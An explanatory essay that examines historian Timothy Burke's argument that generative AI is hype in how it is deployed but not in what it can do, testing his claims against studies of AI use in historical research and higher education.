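# Timothy Burke on AI hype and the claims made for AI

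## Who Timothy Burke is and what he asks about AI

Timothy Burke is a historian at Swarthmore College, a liberal arts college just outside Philadelphia. He writes about generative AI (software that produces text, images or code in response to a request) in a newsletter called Eight by Seven, alongside politics, cooking and university life. He describes the way companies and their supporters now sell and spread generative AI as hype, but says that what the software can do, today and in the near future, is not hype. Burke thinks these claims are compatible, though they seem to conflict.

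Timothy Burke is Peggy Chan Professor in Swarthmore College's history department and works mainly on modern African history, particularly that of southern Africa, according to his faculty profile. His first book, *Lifebuoy Men, Lux Women* (1996), is about commodification, consumption and cleanliness in modern Zimbabwe; Lifebuoy and Lux are brands of soap. His second, *Saturday Morning Fever* (1999), is about growing up with cartoons, and he wrote it with Kevin Burke, according to American Scientist's author biography. On the *About Me* page of his old blog, Burke admits to struggling with a third book, on individual experience in twentieth-century Zimbabwe.

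This background doesn't make him an authority on machine learning, and he doesn't claim to be one, but it helps explain what he notices about AI. He teaches the social history of consumption and the cultural history of the idea of the future, and Swarthmore College lists advertising among his areas of expertise. A historian of consumption is likely to ask who wanted a new product before asking how it works. When Burke compares AI features to the "special ingredients" in toothpaste, he is drawing on a field he has worked in since the 1990s.

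Before his newsletter, Burke wrote a blog, Easily Distracted, which he started in November 2002. He often wrote there about technology, and some of the posts resemble his later essays on AI. In *Yesterday, All Our MOOC Troubles Seemed So Far Away*, from December 2013, he criticized a report from the US president's science advisers on MOOCs, online university courses open to unlimited numbers of students. Promoters had said that these courses would make higher education cheap and open to all. Burke replied that people had hoped the same of each new mass medium, and that this kind of teaching works largely for those who already know how to learn. But he thought the courses were a very good new form of digital publishing. In his AI essays a decade later, he again saw some value in a technology while disputing what its promoters said it was for.

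His May 2015 post on AltSchool, a technology-industry venture in schooling, was harsher. Its backers imagined software that would film the children a teacher wasn't working with and pick out the moments worth reviewing. Burke predicted that "an essentially dumb webcam" would produce hours of tape and that the teacher would have to watch all of it unpaid. "Algorithmic culture isn't semantically aware yet," he wrote, meaning that software did not yet understand what things meant. He was doubting what the technology could do, whereas in his essays on generative AI he is skeptical mainly of how it is sold. In a short June 2016 post on "friendly" AI in science fiction, Burke suggests that such a machine would frighten people mainly by applying the rules their societies already follow, only faster and to everyone.

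### The two essays

The newsletter directory Reletter lists Burke's *Eight by Seven* as a daily with 995 issues. Burke groups his posts under recurring titles, and both essays relevant here appear under "Academia", which covers universities and scholarship.

In *Academia: Is AI Hype? (Yes)*, Burke asks whether generative AI is just meaningless puffery that the large technology companies are pushing according to a familiar blueprint. He was reacting to the praise he kept hearing from boosters, his word for people inside or outside a company who promote AI and play down its problems. Many were fellow academics, and some made claims about historical research, which he could judge for himself.

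Burke's *Academia: The Questions Are Big! It's the Curricula That Got Small* starts from "How Generative AI Fixes What Higher Education Broke", a 2025 white paper by T.J. Kalaitzidis, who works at Brown University. Kalaitzidis says that universities promise exploration and creativity but reward memory and compliance. He argues that generative AI exposes this existing fault because it is good at exactly the performances that universities mistake for learning.

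Burke agrees that most college writing assignments were there to force students through the reading, and he says the same of a writing requirement he helped introduce. He also points out that a class of 750 can't weed anyone out once every student can hand the work to ChatGPT.

Burke stops agreeing with Kalaitzidis when it comes to the remedy. Kalaitzidis wants universities to teach through methods such as apprenticeship, case studies and Socratic questioning, with AI as a "thought partner". Burke answers that people who don't yet know much find this kind of learning extremely hard unless they have years to spend and an expert at their side. Apprentices start with tedious basic tasks, and nobody starts a beginner with a scalpel and a brain. He adds that nobody will accept a degree that takes a decade. He is also wary of the fallback position that students at least need "AI literacy", because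 a course built around today's tools may still be taught after those tools are gone. He says some teachers of media literacy are still describing the internet of the 1990s.

He would instead devote the first year of college to large open questions, without rushing to divide them among the disciplines. He has Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, draw up a list of example questions. Claude is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind most chatbots, trained on very large amounts of text. Burke suggests that reformers might use AI's prestige to get the idea past administrators, and calls this "a deal with the devil that I'd be tempted to sign". Although he complains in the hype essay that AI mostly functions as a marketing hook, here he considers using it as one for a reform he already wanted.

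Neither essay gives a date. Their subtitles play on the nursery rhyme about the child born on each day of the week, which puts the hype essay on a Tuesday and the curriculum essay on a Thursday. The curriculum essay can't be earlier than 2025, the year of Kalaitzidis's paper. It probably came after the hype essay, because Burke refers in it to a "bump in the road" that he had already discussed in his writing on generative AI, namely how much a person has to know beforehand. That is a main point of the hype essay, though he could have had other posts in mind. The hype essay itself contains no evidence of its year.

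The missing date matters because Burke's claims are about "current and near-future" AI, which keeps changing. In *Generative AI and History in 2025*, a review of the year from a historian's point of view, Blevins reports that what many colleagues knew about generative AI twelve or even six months earlier was already out of date. A reader in late 2026 should take Burke's "right now" as a statement about the tools available when he wrote, whether or not it still holds.

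### A yes and a no

Burke answers yes in the second paragraph of the hype essay, with two qualifications: "Yes, right now. Yes, in the ways it is being deployed." He also says there that he will give another answer later in the week. Further down, he previews that answer, saying he ultimately agrees that generative AI's current and near-future capabilities are not hype.

The two answers are compatible only because they have different subjects. The yes is about deployment, meaning how companies sell AI and how people use it, while the no is about capability, meaning what AI can do in skilled hands. Without that distinction they would conflict, because if generative AI were *just* meaningless puffery, it would have no real capabilities for the second answer to describe. Similarly, putting a piano in every dentist's waiting room would be a silly way to deploy pianos, but it wouldn't show what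 a pianist can do with one.

Burke uses "hype" to mean promotion that makes a product seem needed whether or not it serves the people who use it. *Cutting Through the AI Hype* (Coyne, 2026), a University of Michigan policy brief, uses the word in its more common sense, for the sensational stories that spread when nobody is sure what a new technology will be able to do, such as the end of work, the end of the human race, and cures for everything from cancer to climate change. Whether something is hype in Coyne's sense depends on whether the predictions come true, while in Burke's sense it depends on whether users wanted the product and are better off with it. A program that summarized every meeting flawlessly and exceeded every forecast made for it could still be hype for Burke if the people in the meeting had no use for a summary.

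It is unclear which essay, if any, was the second answer Burke promised. The Thursday essay could be it, since he had said "later this week" on a Tuesday. But he doesn't present it as a sequel, it is about the design of a college education, and he is quite wary even when he speaks in AI's favor (he says he hops on board with an eye on the emergency exit). The case for the no therefore has to come from what he grants in both essays, and it is thinner than the case for the yes, which has its own essay.

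### What the yes leaves out

The hype essay's title is much broader than its claim. Burke says early on that he will focus on research, writing and visualization, and he sets two things aside for different reasons.

Burke leaves out coding because he has no expertise in it, though people he trusts tell him that generative AI writes code quickly and accurately when someone prompts it well. He leaves out specialized data analysis in the sciences and in industry because he is already convinced that some uses there are real. In the curriculum essay, he relies on the point about coding when he warns that computer science departments have a serious teaching problem if the only reason they can give for learning to code is that it makes computers do things. That problem arises only if AI can do a fair share of the coding.

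Burke concentrates on the rest because most of the world encounters generative AI through writing, image-making and search. This is an empirical claim that could stop being true. If it did, the answer of yes might still be right about writing and pictures, but it would apply to a smaller part of AI than the title suggests.

These limits determine what can count as evidence against Burke. He conceded at the outset that AI may be useful for tasks like fixing software bugs or finding patterns in protein data, so even a model that fixes bugs better than any programmer doesn't count against his yes. A critic of the yes needs evidence about how AI is deployed in the areas he does cover, such as evidence that people asked for the AI in their office software, or that ordinary users are better served when they write and do research with it. Evidence that AI fails in research and writing even when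 an expert uses it would count against his no.

A 2026 example shows how easily the two get mixed up. In *No More Muddling Through*, a post in the newsletter Generative History, a history teacher describes giving Cowork an old assignment from a First World War class. Cowork is a product in which Anthropic's Claude works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The teacher concludes that agents can now follow an essentially human-like process on such an assignment from start to finish. The assignment involves historical research and writing, so it falls within Burke's limits, and the result appears to count against his claim that AI is hype.

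I don't think the post counts against Burke, or at least not against his "yes". It is about capability, which Burke grants, though perhaps he would not have granted this much. It may even support him on deployment, because he complains about cheating, and an agent that can do the whole assignment makes cheating easier. Generative History says that the capability may not be desirable, and that many people have never seen it because the best models require subscriptions of $100 to $200 a month. If so, the AI that most people come across is less capable than the best that exists, and Burke's two answers depend on roughly that gap.

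Burke doesn't always keep to these limits himself. Near the end of the hype essay, he says that the companies making AI are desperate to have it seem needed and are working to create "a simulation of that need". He makes no exception for code or scientific data, though he says AI is useful for both. Some of the need must therefore be real, and the same companies may be meeting it. His charge holds at most for the uses he set out to discuss, such as AI added to video calls without users asking for it.

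## How Burke says demand for AI is created

In the hype essay, Burke argues that companies put AI into products whose users never asked for it, and that people use it mostly for things that are accepted because nobody looks closely. He also says that promoters inside universities praise it for speeding up work that didn't need to go faster. He then explains who spreads the message, using a comparison to the 1990s. He offers observations rather than figures, so most of the evidence for or against his claims has to come from other people.

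### The special ingredient

Burke thinks most people encounter AI as a selling point, rather than as the tool that boosters praise first for its accuracy and then for making research efficient. Makers of food, cosmetics and toothpaste have long advertised "special ingredients" that barely changed how well the product worked, and he thinks software companies now use AI in the same way. For example, he doesn't need AI to hold a Zoom meeting or read a PDF of a student's essay.

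But an ingredient can work even if nobody asked for it. When fluoride was a special ingredient in toothpaste, few customers probably asked for it by name, but it does prevent tooth decay. Burke is probably right about a good many AI features, but he would need evidence beyond his own annoyance to show how many.

Counting users won't settle whether people want AI. If a company puts a chatbot where people already search, some of them will type into it. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, drew partly on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, some of which came through AI Mode, a part of Google's search engine. The study's survey of 637 American and British scientists is better evidence. Nearly half said they used AI every day as part of their work, so they presumably have a use for it, whereas Burke has none for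 the AI in his PDF reader. But the study also found that scientists use AI more than people in most other occupations do, so the survey is a poor guide to whether the average person in a Zoom meeting wants AI.

Burke had explained years earlier why companies would add things that users don't want, in a January 2016 post about Academia.edu, a commercial site where scholars share their papers. He argued that a social media company backed by venture capital must sooner or later make money in some way its users didn't sign up for, by selling information about them, services to them or what they have made. He blamed the business model, not the technology, and added that a non-profit could have built something like Uber. The post is in Burke (2017), in *Information Technology and Information Literacy*, the technology section of his old blog. It supplies a motive for the "simulation of need" in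 the hype essay, but doesn't prove that companies act on it, since a company under the same pressure might also try to make something people want.

### Work that nobody checks

Burke also objects to what people do with AI once they have it. Students cheat with it, propagandists use it to produce cheap disinformation, and offices use it for routine messages. People who want to save on a lawyer have it write their legal briefs, often badly. This reminds him of drivers who mistook cruise control for an autopilot and had accidents. Cruise control holds a car's speed, which looks a lot like driving on a straight, empty road. Similarly, what AI does can look like writing to an instructor who has five hundred essays to read on the same routine prompt.

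Burke infers that if poor output passes, nobody was reading it with care, and perhaps nobody needed it. AI could therefore help detect unnecessary work, because wherever people find that they can use it, there is either a procedure with little purpose or somebody collecting money for standing in the way. Burke says people use AI to handle make-work, although nobody sells it as a way to detect make-work.

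Burke had made much of this argument before chatbots could write an essay. In March 2016, he wrote about the personal statements that colleges and fellowship committees ask for, and warned that algorithms would relentlessly target anything predictable. He said committees would have to stop asking standard questions if they didn't want standard answers. His May 2015 post on AltSchool argued that technology saves labor mainly where the work was already rote or where middlemen had deliberately made it inefficient. In February 2017, he urged institutions to "mercilessly abandon" unnecessary procedures, including pointless training sessions.

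The last step of this inference is wrong. A fire door still matters in a fire even if nobody has tested it in years. An essay can teach the student who writes it even if the instructor only skims it, and a court has good reason to care whether the cases in a brief exist. Disinformation isn't evidence of a pointless procedure either. Burke first says that the underlying process is badly designed in "a fair number" of instances, but a few sentences later he says it is badly designed wherever current AI is usable.

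The argument also works only while AI is bad. If AI can do useful work as well as useless work, its ability to do a task doesn't show that the task is bureaucracy. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) has an example from Burke's own field, history. Mark Humphries, the historian behind Generative History, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra an 8,002-row transcription of an old merchant's daybook. The model used the sums in the ledger to find and fix errors, checking quantities, prices and totals against 353 images in a few hours. This is about as routine as historical work gets, but it isn't pointless, because anyone who wants to use the daybook needs the figures to be right.

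Some people do check what AI gives them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. The study comes from OpenAI, and its data don't cover checking done outside the chat, so the scientists may have trusted some of the remaining answers blindly and read others carefully. In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, scientists reported spending substantial time verifying AI output.

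These people have a stake in the answer and will put their names to it. Burke's charge is mostly about students who want a passing grade from a tired instructor, and their equivalents in offices, who don't have the same stake. The two studies limit how far his charge applies to research, but they don't address its main examples.

### Speed in the archive

Burke's third charge is about his own field, where some academic promoters say that AI will let historians get through more archival material, faster. Burke replies that there is "no great crisis" that requires this and that nothing depends on it. His better argument is that historians keep changing their questions and interpretations as they read. For example, someone who opens a trading company's letters to find the price of soap may notice that the clerks keep complaining about a missing ship, and end up writing a different book. If a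 machine had given that historian one final meaning for each letter, they would have learned the price of soap and missed the ship.

The remark about a crisis doesn't prove much. Historians want to know about Caribbean ginger even though little depends on their finding out, quickly or slowly. More speed would be worth having if it got them answers they care about.

Many researchers in the sciences think AI meets a real need. Codreanu and colleagues report that surveyed scientists save nearly seven hours a week by using AI, and mostly put the time back into research. These are the scientists' own estimates, in a study co-written by the company that makes Gemini, but it would be odd to say that people who value the extra time had no need of it. Burke could also find support in the survey, because the scientists reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. AI makes it easier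 to come up with hypotheses and analyze data, but it doesn't speed up the experiments. Hall makes the same point in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery is still held back by tasks that AI may not yet do well. Speeding up one stage helps less when work piles up at the next, and a promoter who counts only the hours saved will miss that. The scientists also reported a shift toward safer questions, which should bother Burke more than the backlog does.

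Active History's *Can You Read Two Million Pages?* (2026) describes how Jacob Polay, a doctoral student at the University of Saskatchewan, compared eight systems for finding answers in 20,000 early modern documents. The simplest used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the method behind most products that let people chat with their documents. Software cuts the documents into chunks of a few hundred words and gives each chunk a set of coordinates, so that chunks with similar meanings lie close together. It then passes the chunks closest to the question to an LLM, which writes the answer.

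This tends to fail historians because the passage most similar to a question often doesn't answer it. When Polay asked about sugar exports, plain RAG returned five lyrical descriptions of sugar cane from one book of poetry and nothing from the customs ledgers. So Polay also built a knowledge graph, a map of 218,000 people, places, goods and other entities with 692,000 relationships between them, such as where a crop grew and which port it went to. A system with such a graph can first follow the links from sugar to the documents that mention it, then choose passages by similarity.

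Polay asked each system thirty historical questions of increasing difficulty and graded the answers for groundedness, completeness, accuracy, synthesis and usefulness. Plain RAG scored 48.4 percent. The best off-the-shelf system scored 61.6 percent, which Polay calls unacceptable for a careful historian. Polay's own system, designed to imitate how historians read, scored 71.2 percent. It splits a question into smaller ones, takes notes on each source separately, flags contradictions between sources and queries the graph for numbers. When asked how Caribbean ginger exports changed over sixty years, it gave a sourced, decade-by-decade answer that no single page contained.

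Polay designed the winning system and graded the answers, and thirty questions is a small test. Even so, the result partly counts against Burke, because a historian wanted to ask something that takes thousands of documents to answer, and got an answer. The system also reports disagreements between sources, so it doesn't give the single final meaning that Burke objects to. But a score of 71.2 percent leaves a lot wrong, and Polay had to settle on the question before the machine did the reading. If Burke is right that the best questions turn up during the reading, this kind of test can't measure what a historian loses by leaving the reading to a machine.

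A companion test also gives some support to Burke's complaint about bundling. In Active History's *Stop Choosing Tools. Start Building Them* (2026), Polay ran a hundred pages of early modern text through fifteen programs that tag people, places, commodities and organizations. spaCy, a free tool that humanists often use, scored 20 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67 percent but invented over 450 entities. A small open model that Polay had trained further on hand-picked examples, on a home computer, scored 82 percent. The products made for everybody did worse than the one made by a historian who knew what it was for and didn't have to be persuaded to want it.

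Polay's enthusiasm isn't typical. Elsewhere on Active History, Edward Dunsworth describes historians who have taken up generative AI in research and teaching as "a small but vocal minority", and another contributor writes, "I hate AI."

In the most striking recent case, which has less to do with volume, GPT-6.2 Astra identified the artist of an anonymous sketchbook of an 1808 journey from Montreal to Fort William. Humphries had spent many hours over several years trying to find out who drew it, and the model took 22 minutes with very little prompting. It also correctly predicted that a little-known source in a paper archive would confirm the answer. In a follow-up, *The Implications of Fast History*, Humphries (2026) reports that two museum historians, Abe Zettek and Shawn Patterson, had reached the same answer two years earlier but hadn't published it online. The discovery wasn't new, but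 their finding it independently suggests that it was right and that professionals had wanted it. This question differs from the ones Burke has in mind, though, because it is closed once a historian knows who drew the pictures.

Nils Gilman, who doesn't mention Burke, comes closest to answering him on questions that change. In 1995 Gilman was a graduate student planning to spend a year or so in the library stacks, going through fifty years of journals page by page to trace the idea of "modernization". Then JSTOR, a searchable archive of old journals, became available. Gilman recalls in *AI Is the Historiographical Wave of the Future* that a few days of searching showed him the debate had been liveliest in sociology and political science, though the idea's most famous champion was an economist. He dropped the economics journals and spent the time on the history of American liberalism, which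 gave him his book's main argument. He admits that he lost the chance finds and the wider view that come from reading everything.

Gilman hadn't asked for JSTOR and was looking forward to his year in the stacks. That is awkward for Burke, because people often don't ask for a tool until they have seen one, and because in this case speed changed the question. But JSTOR gave Gilman articles, which he then read. An LLM can give a historian a summary in place of the articles, and Burke objects to that. Gilman's best example for LLMs is an imagined model that maps the ideas and friendships in thousands of letters from the Harlem Renaissance. He also thinks historians should spend more time in physical archives, since most of what is there will probably never be digitized, and Burke probably wouldn't dispute that.

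### What the 1990s prove

Burke writes that the companies selling AI rely on the same kinds of boosters, promoters and "institutional entrepreneurs" who came together in the 1990s to predict that digital technology would bring political and economic utopias. They expected the utopias to follow from what the technology could do, more or less regardless of who owned it or what laws governed it. Burke says these networks of promoters served everyone poorly then and are doing so again.

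Burke knows the history of digital media well, having taught a course on it in 2014. Students read enthusiasts of early online life alongside later critics such as Evgeny Morozov. They also tried chatbots, according to the syllabus Burke posted.

The internet did change a great deal, even though it didn't bring utopia. Anyone who concluded from its promoters in 1996 that it would come to nothing would have been badly wrong. Technologies attract boosters whether or not they turn out to matter. AI's promoters also like to compare it to the internet. Where's Your Ed At's *How to Argue With an AI Booster*, a critic's list of their favorite lines, includes the claims that AI is like the early internet and that it is like the dot-com boom.

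Other precedents support the skeptics. Rough Type's *MOOCs and the distance-learning mirage* collects more than a century of high hopes for distance learning, from a Yale professor who promoted teaching by post around 1885 to the MOOC. In 2012 Sebastian Thrun, who founded the MOOC company Udacity, compared going back to lecturing twenty students to taking the blue pill, which in *The Matrix* returns people to a comfortable illusion. By the end of 2013, as Burke noted at the time, Thrun had concluded that MOOCs couldn't replace ordinary teaching. The analogy doesn't settle whether AI is like the MOOC, which would make the skeptics right, or like the internet, which would make them mostly wrong.

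People who agree about the hype can still disagree about what to do. A writer for the American Association of University Professors describes the recent history of American higher education as "one hype cycle after another" and concludes that professors can keep teaching as before, with a few adjustments. Burke has seen the same cycles, but he thinks universities that carry on as they were in 2015 will fail.

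In 2012 he was more careful about what a precedent can show. In *Listen Up You Primitive Screwheads*, Burke (2012) told a commenter that the history of distance education suggested serious difficulties for anyone hoping to democratize education through new media, but didn't make MOOCs uninteresting or prove that they would fail. He complained that pundits were ignoring those difficulties. He could also be warm about MOOCs. Swarthmore College's *Listen* reports that he told a radio audience free courses might show the public what professors actually do. In February 2016 he objected to judging the internet as a single good or bad thing when people could talk about Wikipedia or Amazon instead. The title "Is AI Hype? (Yes)" doesn't follow that advice very well, though the essay itself is more selective.

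Part of the comparison between MOOCs and AI still holds, because promotion can do harm even when the technology is good. In his December 2013 post on MOOCs, Burke complained that the push for them had drawn energy and money away from "blended learning", which uses technology to improve ordinary classes. He also thought the huge enrollments reflected real interest, mostly among people who had already been to college and missed it. So the demand for MOOCs was partly genuine, but different from the demand their promoters described to investors. Something similar could well be true of AI, even if AI is useful.

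### Literacy, wages and who the customer is

Burke thinks educational technology also has a softer sales pitch. When people argue fiercely about whether a technology is necessary, somebody proposes that everyone should at least become literate in it, because nobody can make a free choice about something they don't understand. In the curriculum essay Burke calls this "a conventional move on the gameboard of ed-tech". The proposal gets the technology into the curriculum before anyone has settled whether it belongs there, even though it sounds neutral. Burke says both scoundrels and saints can make this move. His example is Raskolnikov, the murderer in *Crime and Punishment*, whom he describes as having more or less talked himself into literacy in murder so that he could decide whether to commit more.

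This is funny, but somewhat unfair. Burke grants that more people need to understand generative AI so that they don't mistake it for something else, and if universities won't teach them, the companies will. One way to tell a lesson from a sales pitch is to ask whether a student could finish the course, decide against using AI and still get a good grade. Burke suspects that most sellers aren't so ambitious anyway. He says many of those selling AI to universities offer only to make the existing dysfunctions cheaper and more efficient.

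Burke doesn't pursue the question of "cheaper for whom" very far. Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer do in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, an essay that doesn't mention him. They define hype as a promise that AI can do something it can't, which is narrower than Burke's idea of a product made to seem needed. They agree that there is plenty of hype, but argue that getting rid of it would solve hardly any of the problems they care about, because AI serves some political and economic purposes well even when it works badly.

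One of Blix and Glimmer's cases is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" program, which uses AI to cancel the visas of non-citizens over their speech. The program will flag some of the wrong people, but they argue that if the aim is to frighten people into silence, such errors help, because nobody can be sure of being safe. Another of their cases is wages. Employers need only an AI good enough to make the threat of replacement believable, or cheap enough to be worth a drop in quality, even if it can't match their workers. Blix and Glimmer compare this to IKEA furniture, which came to dominate its market even though it doesn't survive many house moves. They say the advertising is aimed at investors and corporate customers, but workers hear it as a threat.

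Burke comes close to this point when he mentions a "predatory political economy", but he mostly judges AI by whether it serves the person using it, which leaves out cases where the customer is someone else. A propagandist gets exactly what he wants from a machine that produces disinformation cheaply. An office worker may never have asked for AI, but the manager may have, for reasons that the toothpaste example doesn't explain. Blix and Glimmer argue from cases rather than measurements, and their view that AI will push wages down is a forecast. But if they are even partly right, some of the need that Burke calls a simulation is a real need of the people who buy AI.

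## What Burke thinks AI can do, now and later

Burke gives his highest estimate of AI at the end of the hype essay, where he says its real uses are as "sophisticated extensions of human capabilities and skills" that take years to build. He argues that anyone who wants good work from AI must already know a great deal about the subject, and that people gain this knowledge slowly, by studying and by making things themselves. Companies, he says, are pushing AI on people who don't have that knowledge yet, as a substitute for acquiring it. He thinks those people may never learn enough to use AI well, and that by the time everyone understands this, it will be too late to undo.

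Much of the argument depends on the claim that people need prior knowledge to use AI well. If beginners can get good work out of AI, cutting their learning short may still harm them, but it won't stop them from using AI well.

### Finding an answer and judging it

Burke says this problem is older than AI. To use a card catalog, people had to know what it was and what they were looking for. Even when Google search was at its best, they had to know enough to change their keywords, refocus the search and use what they found to improve the next one.

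The comparison is good but only partly helps him, because each of these tools made finding things easier. The historian Lara Putnam wrote in 2016, in a passage that beSpacific reposted, "For the first time, historians can find without knowing where to look." She added that historians hadn't become any faster at reading their sources accurately or judging their significance, so they made "rookie mistakes" about places they didn't know well. A chatbot makes finding easier still, since someone who doesn't know the right keyword can describe the thing in ordinary words. If AI needs expert users, it must be mainly because someone has to judge its answers.

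Emily Gasser, a linguist at Swarthmore, draws a harsher conclusion from this than Burke does. In The Swarthmore Phoenix's *Office Hours* (2025), a collection of faculty opinions in the student newspaper, Gasser argues that LLMs are useless for scholarship because only people who know enough to verify an answer can trust it, and they didn't need to ask. If Gasser is right, even the knowledgeable user Burke describes gains nothing.

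But checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Blevins describes a line from an Albany merchant's 1758 ledger, which Mark Humphries had given to Google's Gemini 3.0 to transcribe. The line records a loaf of sugar, followed by "145 @1/4" and "0 19 1". Blevins is a historian but not a specialist in colonial bookkeeping, and he had no idea what the numbers meant. Gemini correctly interpreted 145 as a weight of 14 pounds 5 ounces.

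Anyone who knows that a shilling is twelve pence can check this in a minute, even if they could never have worked out the entry themselves. The price is one shilling and fourpence a pound, or 16 pence, and the total is 19 shillings and a penny, or 229 pence. Dividing 229 by 16 gives 14 and five sixteenths, and a pound is sixteen ounces, so the weight is 14 pounds 5 ounces.

The ledger is easy to check because the sums have to come out right. A summary of two hundred letters is harder, because a user can only learn what it leaves out by reading the letters, and then Gasser's objection applies in full. So how much a user needs to know depends heavily on how hard the answer is to check, which Burke's rule leaves out.

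The political theorist Corey Robin thought users needed quite a lot of knowledge to use ChatGPT well, until his daughter tried it. In *How ChatGPT changed my plans for the fall* (Robin 2023), he describes how she refined her prompts until the essays became specific and answered the question. He had assumed that a student who could do this could have written the paper anyway. He concluded that students only need to be able to tell good work from bad.

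Burke is worried about the same ability when he writes of people who can't tell knowledge from slop, which is low-quality AI output that people publish or store as if it were worthwhile work. He thinks the ability takes far longer to acquire than Robin thinks it does, perhaps because he has research in mind and Robin was thinking of college papers. A student may know what a good five-page paper looks like and still miss a false statement about colonial Zimbabwe.

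### How much the user contributes

Some historians describe AI's limits in stronger terms than Burke does. In *Generative AI and the Work of History*, Heppler (2025) argues that generative AI "cannot generate new knowledge" because it can't answer without existing material and won't suggest a new way of thinking about sources. If so, people would have to supply all the new ideas, and "extension" would be exactly the right word for AI.

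GPT-6.2 Astra identified the artist of Humphries's 1808 sketchbook, which gives some reason to doubt this claim. The model worked from existing sources, as Heppler would expect, but it found an answer that Humphries had sought for years and that the two historians who already knew it hadn't published online. Heppler's claim is too strong if an answer pieced together from old sources counts as new knowledge, as it often does among historians, but the sketchbook doesn't refute the claim if new knowledge requires a new way of thinking about the sources.

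The case is awkward for Burke too, since he writes that the most useful deployment of AI "absolutely requires that you already know a great deal". Humphries had to know a lot to care who drew the pictures and to assess the answer, but he put hardly any of that knowledge into the request. But one success doesn't show how often a beginner's requests would work this well.

Translation gives Burke better support. Sibelan Forrester, who teaches languages at Swarthmore, reported in The Swarthmore Phoenix in November 2025 that AI turns every third-person singular pronoun in Estonian into "he". Estonian uses the same word for "he" and "she", so a reader who knows no Estonian gets a fluent sentence about a man and can't tell that it might be about a woman. Newer models may handle Estonian better, but readers who don't know the original language still won't be able to check a translation themselves.

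A mistake in AI translation does little harm when someone is using a phone to bargain in a market, which Forrester thinks must be fun. Forrester's other example is a refugee from South America who speaks little Spanish and can describe what they fled only in a language that the AI has never been trained on. An official who relies on the translation may not realize that anything is wrong with it.

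### What beginners lose

Burke says AI is "brutally short-circuiting" the processes by which people gain knowledge and learn to express themselves. Emad Masroor, who teaches engineering at Swarthmore, uses the same image in The Swarthmore Phoenix and asks whether someone who can do something only with a chatbot's help really knows how to do it. He thinks struggle is more or less the whole point of education. Warren Snead, a political scientist, compares writing to physical exercise, where the process matters more than the outcome.

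Some uses of AI take away nothing worth learning. Federica Zoe Ricci, a statistician, mentions converting an assignment from one file format to another, which is presumably not something students take statistics to learn. According to The Swarthmore Phoenix's *Campus Discussions* (2026), whether a use of AI counts as "cognitive off-loading", or handing one's thinking to a machine, seems to depend on the assignment's purpose. A translation program would defeat the purpose of a Russian exercise, but it does no harm to a physics student who wants to read a Russian abstract.

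Snead also cites early research in which people who wrote with AI showed significantly less brain activity than people who wrote without it. This fits Burke's complaint about AI as a substitute for learning, but the evidence is indirect, because brain activity during a task doesn't measure what anyone learned from it.

Burke's view that AI is not a tool for beginners is harder to defend, because students are beginners and some of their teachers see good uses for it. Syon Bhanot, an economist at Swarthmore, encourages students to use AI where it can significantly improve their learning, such as help with coding in Stata, a statistics program. But this is a teacher's judgment rather than a measurement, and Burke left coding out of his argument.

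T.J. Kalaitzidis, whose white paper Burke discusses in the curriculum essay, might not accept the kind of research that Snead cites. By Burke's account, Kalaitzidis thinks critics of AI are using conventional evidence about learning to defend a kind of education that was already indefensible. Burke's reply that AI's promoters use conventional evidence too is fair, but it doesn't help him much. If the usual tests can't show whether students have learned anything, they can't show that AI has stopped them from learning, and Burke doesn't offer another measure in either essay. He would do better to accept the usual tests as imperfect evidence.

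Burke also draws the line between beginners and experts too sharply. Someone may have learned a great deal twenty years ago and stopped learning since. In *Perils of the New Armchair Scholarship* (2026), the historian Dan Cohen warns that academics who lean too heavily on AI risk becoming "paper-thin", like nineteenth-century scholars who wrote about the world without engaging with it deeply.

Slop adds to the beginner's difficulties. Burke fears that it will fill existing databases and archives. Blevins found it on YouTube, where a channel called Historian Sleepy had posted 286 AI-generated history videos in seven months. Each was two to three hours long and had tens of thousands of views. A historian of Sumer can ignore the one about the Sumerians, but a curious teenager may take it for a good introduction. People need reliable material to become knowledgeable, and slop makes that material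 harder to find for those who can't yet tell the difference.

Burke doesn't explain why all this would be too late to undo. His colleague Sam Handlin, a political scientist, comes closer by asking what will happen when children have relied on AI for essays and math homework throughout school. Handlin expects fewer of them to be ready for demanding college work, and those children won't get their school years back. But adults can learn things they missed, and teachers can change how they teach. Ricci already gives more weight to in-class exams. Slop in an archive may be harder to remove, because somebody has to find it first.

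The prediction is also hard to test. Burke expects people to understand the harm only once it is irreversible, so he could say that a lack of visible harm today doesn't prove him wrong. If a generation used AI heavily at school and could still write and reason without it as well as earlier students did, that would be good evidence against him.

### A mirror and a mentor

Burke accepts about half of what Kalaitzidis says about AI. Kalaitzidis calls it a "mirror" in which educators have to see what education has become. Burke compares it to a device Bertolt Brecht used in his plays to remind audiences that they were watching a performance. But the paper "doesn't convince me that AI is actually the fix", Burke writes, and he thinks Kalaitzidis oversells it.

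On this view, when ChatGPT passes a course, people should think less of the course rather than more of ChatGPT. That conclusion is hasty, because a pocket calculator can pass any arithmetic test, yet the test still shows whether a child without one can add. If AI can pass an exam, a pass no longer proves that the student did the work. Burke and Kalaitzidis need other evidence to judge whether the exam measured learning when students had to do it themselves.

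Like Burke, the university administrator Daniel Lyons says in *AI Poses Opportunities, Risks for Higher Education* (2026) that AI is exposing old flaws in universities, especially their reliance on exams, term papers and grades as stand-ins for learning. Lyons is more hopeful than Burke about the remedy and thinks AI can help struggling students catch up. He cites Benjamin Bloom's 1984 finding that average students with a one-to-one tutor did better by two standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 98 percent of it.

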